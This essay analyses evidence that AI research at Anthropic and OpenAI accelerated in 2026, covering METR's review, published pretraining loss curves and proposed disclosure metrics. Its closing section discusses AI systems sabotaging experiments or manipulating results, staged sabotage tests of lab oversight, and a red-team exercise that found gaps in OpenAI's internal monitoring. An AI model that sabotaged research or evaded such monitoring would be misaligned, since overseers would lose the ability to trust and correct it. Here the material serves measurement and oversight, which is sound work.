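An outsider who plots models by release date misses any that the lab is still using privately. Suppose a lab's score rises by 15 points a year until October and by 30 points a year after that, and each model reaches customers six months after it reaches staff. By the following October, staff have seen a gain of 30 points over the year. Customers have seen a gain of 22.5, from six months at the old pace and six at the new. An outsider comparing that year with the one before will calculate that progress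 sped up by a factor of 1.5, although the true factor is 2.

Anthropic gave METR scores for models it had not released, and METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. These models' scores kept rising quickly after the jump with Claude Mythos Preview, which rules out a single jump with no other change in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that someone looking only at public models could argue for that interpretation (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Including the internal models also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for a recent Haiku model, Anthropic's smallest line.

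The newest internal models probably account for most of that increase. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different subsets of models. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and the scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. At the new pace of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress.

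The choice of dates can also distort the comparison, as it could with Mythos Preview in April. Dating old models by release and new ones by internal use would make a lab's steady progress appear to accelerate somewhat.

The shape of the curve remains uncertain even with the internal models included. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. The distinction matters for forecasting because a jump might come from a one-off move to a larger model, while a steeper slope can continue. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its earlier pace for much of 2026 and reached double the earlier pace only recently. dprkay also points out that, with error bars this wide, the bend could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

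### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 at 80%. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

By that calculation, AI alone had not doubled Anthropic's pace even by October. This gives some support to the public wording in August, which compared research with and without AI. The figures fall short of Anthropic's threshold if the second condition requires AI to explain the whole doubling, but come very close if AI only has to be the main cause.

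METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. The report quotes eleven Anthropic researchers. According to dprkay, two of them mentioned hiring, one as the most important factor. Another researcher's "favored interpretation" appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

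*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread dating from 2024, offers a more specific alternative. Epoch AI had found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, argues that OpenAI's models were behind that change and that Anthropic's did not speed up in the same way until late 2025. On this view, each company has sped up once, by a factor of about 2, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year late. Nobody credited coding assistants with the earlier speedup, because they were not good enough in 2024.

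This would help explain why the acceleration falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, some of whom had already sped up. It would also count against the threshold, because the cause would be a training method rather than automation. But METR had seen Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Both accounts could be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI has since kept it going. METR's findings suggest this, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so nostalgebraist's readers cannot check whether METR ruled out the alternative.

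Cotra instead asked how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra allowed for a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and in a simple model that gives them equal weight, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because good ideas also become harder to find, Cotra settled on roughly 10.

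Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times from internal models, which fits surprisingly well. However, how much such a gain speeds up progress is as disputed as it was in April. Anthropic estimated then that doubling progress would take a 40-fold gain in productivity, which implies that a 12-fold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 1.6. Greenblatt's estimate implies a factor of 2.7. The 12-fold figure is also self-reported, and METR found in its own trial that self-reports of this kind were badly wrong.

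METR also learned that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic left METR's top-level conclusions unchanged but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that it was removing confidential details that might help rival labs move faster. METR says it saw, but could not describe, important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In May, METR had recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency because doing so could reveal an acceleration early. By the autumn METR had seen such figures, but they had not been made public.

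Anthropic's reason is believable for much of this material. A rival that learned which stage of training was improving fastest, or what was holding Anthropic back, would know better where to put its own researchers. Outsiders can't tell whether every redaction was necessary. METR found some difficult even to describe without revealing what they covered.

The missing evidence might not have ended the argument, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine them. But outsiders, who did not see that evidence, might have interpreted it differently from METR.

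METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The timing is unfortunate because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to improve capabilities more slowly, and a lab's division of computing power is one of the few signs of whether it is acting on such a call. Anthropic presumably knew the answer, but dropping the check is only weak evidence that it was embarrassing, because concern about confidentiality or a shortage of time could have led to the same decision.

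METR disclosed its ties to Anthropic. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Amodei had recommended METR by name as an outside evaluator, which gives both sides a reason to keep the relationship friendly.

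It is less obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to go public, and investors might have welcomed news that its research had doubled in speed. But regulators might not have, and a lower figure would have made the company look more cautious. Readers therefore cannot correct METR's estimate for Anthropic's interests simply by raising or lowering it.

### Whether the result should have surprised anyone

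Cotra called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Other well-informed people had also expected less acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had judged it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything four times faster.

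Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that they were surprised. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in September, in the Opus 5.5 system card, and at about 1.7 in the Haiku card. In the same month, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main cause of recent advances. Mowshowitz thought that people with inside information had been saying publicly for some time that it was alarming, so outsiders should have expected it to alarm METR too.

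Readers had good reason to discount those statements, because nearly all of them came from Anthropic and several rested on measures known to be poor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR had also shown in its May review that Anthropic's staff survey proved little, so a careful reader of that review could reasonably have put less weight on the next figure Anthropic published.

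How far METR's verdict should move readers depends on what they believed before. Suppose the verdict is six times as likely if Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled as if it hasn't. A reader who already trusted Anthropic's figures and put the chance of a doubling at 80% should go to 96%. A sceptic who started at 20% should move much further, but only to 60%. Mowshowitz's complaint is about the starting point, and the outcome favours Mowshowitz on that, though not decisively. The top of Greenblatt's range, 1.3, is about the lowest figure that would not have surprised METR.

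METR's report raised the public estimate of the acceleration only from 1.7 to 1.9. Its other findings were harder to get from earlier documents. METR had checked Anthropic's data itself, ruled out training compute as the cause, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Cotra calculates that if faster research keeps producing models that speed it up further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The absence of bottlenecks is therefore perhaps the report's most consequential finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Mowshowitz, who was grateful that Anthropic had allowed the investigation, supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

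## The training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

METR saw figures on Anthropic's pretraining but could not publish them. On 22 November 2026, 17 days after METR's report came out, OpenAI released such figures for its own models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic released its own on 4 December. Labs had long treated pretraining loss as one of their most sensitive numbers. Outsiders, who had relied on rumours and benchmark scores to judge how OpenAI's pretraining was going, could now check some of their guesses.

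### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI reported its pretraining loss as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a test text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ to the second and so on, the formula is:

*log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n*

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and their average is 0.84. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or 2.3, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens each time.

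The size of a change in perplexity depends on which logarithm OpenAI used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains OpenAI's chart using natural logarithms and per-token averages, the usual convention. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, however, OpenAI plotted loss on its own code in bits per word, which implies base-2 logarithms, and GPT-4 scored somewhat above 1 bit. OpenAI now gives GPT-4 a log-perplexity of about 0.91, which equals 1.31 bits if the logarithms are natural. If the two test texts are similar, 1.31 bits fits the old chart and 0.91 bits would be too low, so OpenAI probably used natural logarithms.

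### What OpenAI released, and why

OpenAI scored 13 models on a fixed set of its own internal code, which it had kept out of their training data. Private code is a good test because a model can't have memorised it from the internet. OpenAI had relied on this test for years, and outsiders knew about it before they knew the scores. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an interview with the team that trained that model, quotes a team member who called the internal codebase "a very good held out" and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on that code.

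overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news story about Anthropic's reply, gives the one for GPT-4.5. The last two columns of the table assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
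| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

These small differences in loss add up over a long text. In a 100-token passage, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 does.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the post. Journalists had named him in 2023 as one of the researchers behind Q*. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from training a model to compress a huge body of text, and that progress in compression is the key to understanding how AI advances. (A good predictor is also a good compressor, because likely tokens can have short codes.) Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought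 that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this. The post proposes that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, which they could hardly do if none of them had published its loss.

OpenAI may also have liked how the chart looked. A year earlier, it would have shown almost no improvement since GPT-4. By November 2026 the line ended in a steep fall, which suited a company that wanted to look like a leader. But the chart also shows the flat years, which OpenAI could have left out by starting in 2025. Including them makes the chart more credible than a launch post that reports only good results.

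### METR's fit

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The slope changes in February 2026.

| Period | Fall in log-perplexity per year | Fall in perplexity per year, with natural logarithms | The same, with logarithms to base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.2% | 1.5% |
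| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 14.4% | 10.2% |

The later slope is 7.1 times the earlier one, and this ratio doesn't depend on the logarithm. At these rates, the loss fell further in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before. METR left out the last point on OpenAI's chart, an unreleased internal model.

Techkoll's Swedish news story *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later widened its estimate to a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. The data include only 13 models over four years, with just a few after the break, so adding or removing one model can move the later line a good deal.

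The earlier slope also averages two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3. So "seven times faster" compares 2026 with a period that was mostly stagnant. Starting the comparison at GPT-4 would give a much larger ratio.

METR dates the models by release, which may also distort the slope. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended. If it had cut a delay like that from seven months to two over a ten-month period, the models it released in that period would cover fifteen months of pretraining progress, and the loss would seem to fall 1.5 times as fast as it did. That could explain a little of the change in slope, but far less than a factor of seven.

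### The flat years

In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, claimed that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. OpenAI's data mostly support this. The loss is about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

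GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876, is the exception. OpenAI therefore completed a larger run after GPT-4o and got a better base model from it. But GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level, which suggests that OpenAI didn't build its later main models on GPT-4.5. The claim is right about the models that most customers used, but too strong if it covers every run OpenAI finished. SemiAnalysis still identified the stagnation the year before OpenAI published any figures.

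The loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so the matching figures for GPT-4o and o1 also support the common guess that they share a base model and that nearly all of o1's advantage came from later training.

Outsiders were wrong to conclude from OpenAI's slow progress that pretraining in general had stopped working. Raschka, who had argued in 2025 that pretraining was boring rather than plateauing, welcomed the chart as support, and it does show that large improvements were still possible. For OpenAI's own models, though, "plateau" fairly describes most of 2023 to 2025.

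Even during those years, OpenAI may have been making progress that the curve doesn't show. If a lab finds a way to train equally good models with half the computing power, it can train a better model for the same money or an equally good one for less. If it chooses the second option, its loss stays flat even though its methods have improved.

### Is the break real?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because every model is tested on the same text. An unusually easy or difficult passage affects all the models similarly, so to produce a steady fall, the text would have to happen to favour one new model after another.

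A more specific worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 4% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so an equally good model will have a higher loss per token. GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 0.95 with the new tokenizer, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the uncorrected chart hides. But this distortion would have arisen in 2024. It could make the flat years look flatter than they were, and so inflate METR's ratio, but it can't explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

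Ord has also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, while recent models train on more code than older ones did. A model can get better at predicting code without getting better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) avoided this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on different collections of text and compared them on simple benchmarks, because they decided that comparing their loss on one fixed dataset, as OpenAI's chart does, would be unfair. Newer models may also have seen more recent versions of the public software that OpenAI's code uses, which would make the code easier to predict.

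Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence that the choice of text matters less than Ord fears. Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text written after all the models were trained, and corrected for their different tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and Ivanov's main result was about the same for each kind. But the agreement was weaker for individual datasets, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset from one company.

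METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll. A quirk in OpenAI's test code can't explain a change in Anthropic's curve, which Anthropic measured on different data. The break in the trend is therefore probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

### More computing power

If the break is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI trained much larger models. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, but OpenAI did not publish one.

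GPT-4.5 allows a rough estimate of the computing power needed to reach a loss of 0.76. According to the notes on the team's interview, OpenAI's convention was that each whole version number stood for 100 times as much computing power, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 stands for about 10 times as much. That step lowered the loss by 0.034. A loss of 0.76 is another 0.116 lower. If each tenfold increase in computing power continued to lower the loss by 0.034, reaching 0.76 would take about 2,600 times as much computing power as GPT-4.5.

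No lab could expand that much in two years. The exchange rate is crude, because the tokenizer change may hide part of GPT-4.5's improvement and OpenAI may not have got as much from that run as it could have. But larger runs usually bring diminishing returns, which would raise the figure. Unless the estimate is very far off, better methods or data must account for much of the progress.

Anthropic's experience also shows that a lab can make great progress without enormous training runs, though OpenAI may have gone about it differently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that this surprised the industry, which had assumed much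 larger runs.

### Two years of research at once

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the LessWrong forum, argues that the break needs no special explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, around the time of the break in METR's fit.

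On this account, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements in 2024 and 2025, but the company had no successful large run in which to use them. Once it fixed its problems, it could apply them all together and use the computing power that had since become available. gw estimates that about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Large training runs usually take three or four months, which leaves time for one or more further increases in scale. gw considers this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

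Patel and Han estimate that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs another 3.7 times. Together that is a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year, so two years of unused research would add a factor of only 3.5. But they tested published methods on small models, and a frontier lab may well move faster. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies, which would mean a factor of 100 over two years. At that rate, and if the GPT-4.5 estimate is roughly right, OpenAI would have needed about 26 times as much computing power as GPT-4.5 to account for the rest of the fall, which is a lot but not absurd for a company that had been buying chips for two years. gw's account can therefore produce a fall of this size without any help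 from AI, but only if OpenAI's private methods improved much faster than published ones.

### AI-driven research

The break came as AI systems were taking over more of the labs' work, and METR had just attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. AI is therefore a plausible cause at OpenAI too.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. If pretraining took three or four months for a model released in February or March 2026, OpenAI had settled on most of the methods by late 2025, when AI tools were less capable. The tools could have contributed to the start of the break, but they more plausibly explain the continued fall later in 2026.

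OpenAI's own figures on its research are also mixed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) discusses a report that OpenAI published in November, shortly before the loss curve. Since July, researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% and the amount of code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If researchers learn mainly from experiments, the extra code may not lead to better methods much sooner. The experiments could have become better chosen or more informative, which a count wouldn't show. The surge in tool use began in July, so it can't have caused a break in February.

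AI could still take over the work of improving training data. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements came from simple trial and error, in which researchers train models on different data and see which does better. Automated researchers should be good at running such experiments.

My best guess from the public evidence is that gw's account explains the start of the break, and that AI contributed more as the year went on.

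### What would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to very different forecasts. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. gw's reading of the chart implies that GPT-6.2 has a loss of about 0.76. At the pace METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range in five or six months. If 2026 was mostly a year of catching up, the average pace since GPT-4 is a better guide. Based on gw's figure for GPT-6.2, the loss has fallen by an average of about 0.041 a year since GPT-4, and at that pace the same improvement would take one and a half to two years.

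If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old research, whereas research driven by AI should keep the loss falling quickly. Mowshowitz points to a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's internal model, so the fall had not ended by November, but one more model is consistent with both explanations.

OpenAI could settle part of the question now by separating the gains from better methods from the gains from added computing power. Davidson illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a lab trained its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with three times as many. The lab calculates from its older training runs that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, ten times as many as the 2025 model used. The larger run accounts for a factor of 3, and the new methods account for the remaining factor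 of about 3.3.

However, some methods only help in large runs, so part of that 3.3 depends on the added computing power. To remove this effect, the lab can train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, the new methods reduce the computation needed at the old scale by a factor of 2.5. Davidson wants companies to publish such results. Even then, outsiders couldn't tell whether people or AI systems had found the new methods unless they knew when OpenAI made each major improvement and how much AI had contributed to it.

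### Why benchmark scores did not jump too

METR found no sudden speed-up in OpenAI's benchmark scores, either in Epoch AI's index (ECI) or in its own, although one might be expected if OpenAI's base models suddenly began to improve much faster. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December, which is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

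This fits the history of OpenAI's models. nostalgebraist dates the acceleration in their index scores to 2024, when reasoning models arrived and the loss was flat. The models may have improved mostly through reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 and more through pretraining in 2026, so their index scores could keep rising at a similar pace while the source of the gains changed. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports.

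An outsider following only the index would therefore have missed the change in 2026. Similarly, an outsider following only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

### Anthropic's reply

On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other labs to publish their own figures, and Anthropic did so four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called OpenAI's article a valuable contribution and said Anthropic was "responding in kind". The exchange resembles the unravelling argument on a small scale, since Anthropic's silence would have been more conspicuous after its main rival published.

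OpenAI's chart starts with GPT-3.5, from 2022. Anthropic's curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Outsiders learned this within weeks.

Kaplan considers loss a flawed basis for a limit but an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. oaoage summarises three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Labs can change the loss figure by changing the training data or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

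OpenAI's models illustrate the first drawback.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

oaoage labels the scores AECI, but Kaplan's section on them is titled "Loss and ECI trends over time", so they are more likely to be on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart although their losses are almost identical. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Pretraining still matters, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without o3's training in reasoning. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

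Ivanov estimated how much progress, on average, does not show up in a loss curve. Open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 gained 6.9 index points a year even when their base models were equally good. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress did not depend on lower loss. The 95% interval for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed labs.

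Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loss can mislead. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A lab that wanted to stay above a limit on loss could look for subtler ways to make its model seem bad at predicting text. This is less of a worry for the curves published so far, because the labs had no limit to avoid, but it would become more of a worry if reported losses began to have consequences.

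### Comparing the two curves

Each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a lower loss does not mean a lab has the better model. One company's code may be more repetitive, or its tokenizer may split code into smaller and more predictable pieces. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan advises comparing only the shapes of the curves.

Even the slopes are hard to compare between labs. If one lab reported loss in bits and the other with natural logarithms, the first lab's curve would fall 1.44 times as fast for the same improvement. Differences between the test texts can have a similar effect. Comparing each lab's slope with its own earlier slope, as METR did for OpenAI, is safer because a constant difference in units cancels out.

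By that comparison, OpenAI's break is sharper. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That is roughly what gw's account predicts, since a lab that had kept applying its research would have had a smaller backlog to release. But the account does not explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, since Anthropic had no comparable two-year gap to make up. More computing power or help from AI is a likelier cause there, and either could have contributed at OpenAI too.

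## Proposals for what labs should disclose in place of papers

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their loss curves, and either could stop if its curve became embarrassing or too useful to a rival. Several researchers and organisations have proposed that labs instead regularly report an agreed set of figures, including unflattering ones.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 metrics meant to measure how much AI research AI systems now do, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

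### Fourteen metrics

Labs would have to collect most of the figures themselves, because they have the records. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, and that outside groups estimate others from public sources and supply survey questions and software.

| Metric | Who would collect or receive it | Neglected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
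| Scores on AI research tests | Lab, outside evaluators | In part | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Lab, outside evaluators | In part | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that a lab's oversight catches | Lab | No | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | Lab, outside evaluators | No | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Lab | No | Low to moderate |
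| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Lab, with outside help on questions | In part | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Lab, reporting to government | Yes | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Lab, with outside software | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Lab | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Lab, reporting to government | Yes | Moderate to high |
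| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Lab, outside estimates | Yes | Moderate to high |
| How the lab divides its computing power | Lab, reporting to government; outside estimates | Yes | High |
| Computing's share of research spending | Lab, reporting to government | Yes | Moderate |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Lab | Yes | Moderate to high |

For the metrics marked "in part", the missing part is mainly a comparison between safety and capabilities research. Labs often publish test scores, but outsiders can't tell from the scores whether AI is speeding up one kind of research more than the other.

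The list of neglected metrics leaves out compute efficiency, the fall in computing power needed to reach a given score. Someone who mainly wants to know how fast a lab is progressing should probably put it first, because most of the metrics on the list measure automation or oversight.

METR has been asking for some of this information for longer. In March 2025 it advised the US government to measure how far the leading AI developers had automated their research, and to prepare to require reports on large training runs if circumstances warranted it. It has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR wants developers to share more about how they train their models, including unreleased ones, and what those models can do.

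### What outsiders could conclude from the figures

Labs already publish the share of new code that AI writes, a measure of automation that is not among the 14. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has put it at 50%. A post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that even at 90%, engineers' productivity would rise by less than a factor of 2, rather than the factor of 10 a reader might assume, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

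Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines of code a week but now adds 9,000 from an AI system. The AI's share of the code is 90%. If the added lines are mostly throwaway scripts, worth as much as 500 of the engineer's own, output has risen by half. The lab could truthfully announce a higher share by letting AI agents save more throwaway scripts.

Compute efficiency is harder to inflate this way because it is measured at a fixed level of performance. If a lab used to cut the computing power needed for a given score to a third each year and now cuts it to a ninth, it is making two years of its old progress in one. An outsider still would not know whether AI, human researchers or better data had produced the gain. The lab could also be using less computing power to reach 50% on a test while its best score stayed at 75%.

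A lab can inflate this figure by choosing where to measure it. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. A lab with a similar improvement could truthfully publish either number. Requiring results at several scales and several test scores would remove much of this freedom.

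Computing's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share, is easy to calculate:

*capital share = research computing costs / total research spending × 100*

A lab that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it spends $18 billion on computing the next year and still $2 billion on everything else, the share rises to 90%. The share may have risen because AI took over work that the lab would otherwise have hired people to do, or just because the lab paid for a larger training run.

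Labs don't always want their capital share to look high. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. If the lab in the example could classify $10 billion of its computing costs as the cost of making a product, its capital share would stay at 80%. Using standard tax definitions of research spending would make this harder. Disclosing how the lab divides its computing power would also help, since growing use by its own AI agents is better evidence of automation than growing use for training, but this division is one of the two most sensitive metrics on the list.

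Counts of subversion, such as AI systems sabotaging experiments or manipulating results, have a different weakness, because a lab can lower its count by monitoring less. If 100 attempts occur at each of two labs, and the first catches 80 while the second catches 10, the second lab will look eight times safer. According to PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged that disclosure in general has this problem, since developers may avoid looking for risks they would have to report.

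The staged sabotage tests, in which a lab instructs an AI system to misbehave and records how often its oversight notices, could partly correct for this. If a lab reports 10 real attempts and its oversight catches 10% of staged ones, the true number is probably nearer 100, or higher if real attempts are harder to spot. An incident count is almost meaningless without a detection rate, which is a reason to give these tests a higher priority than Chan and colleagues do. Outsiders can help run them. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

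Survey results depend heavily on the questions, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's survey. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders write the survey they would like labs to give their staff. The commenter also objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI, because a company with AI systems starts to do different work.

Even accurate figures might give little warning. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened. Research speed can also grow much faster than the share of work that is automated. If AI does a fraction *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Raising the fraction from 50% to 60% increases the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it from 5 to 10 times. Researchers also have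 to wait for experiments, so the real gains would be smaller, but automating the last few tasks could still speed up research the most.

### Public figures, auditors and compulsion

Outsiders could get this information in three ways.

| Route | What the public gets | What can stay hidden | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular public figures | Numbers that anyone can reanalyse | The records behind the numbers | The lab |
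| Auditors with confidential access | Conclusions and some evidence | Most of the evidence | The lab, if the arrangement is voluntary |
| Compulsion | Whatever officials release | Anything that officials keep secret or nobody recorded | Officials or courts |

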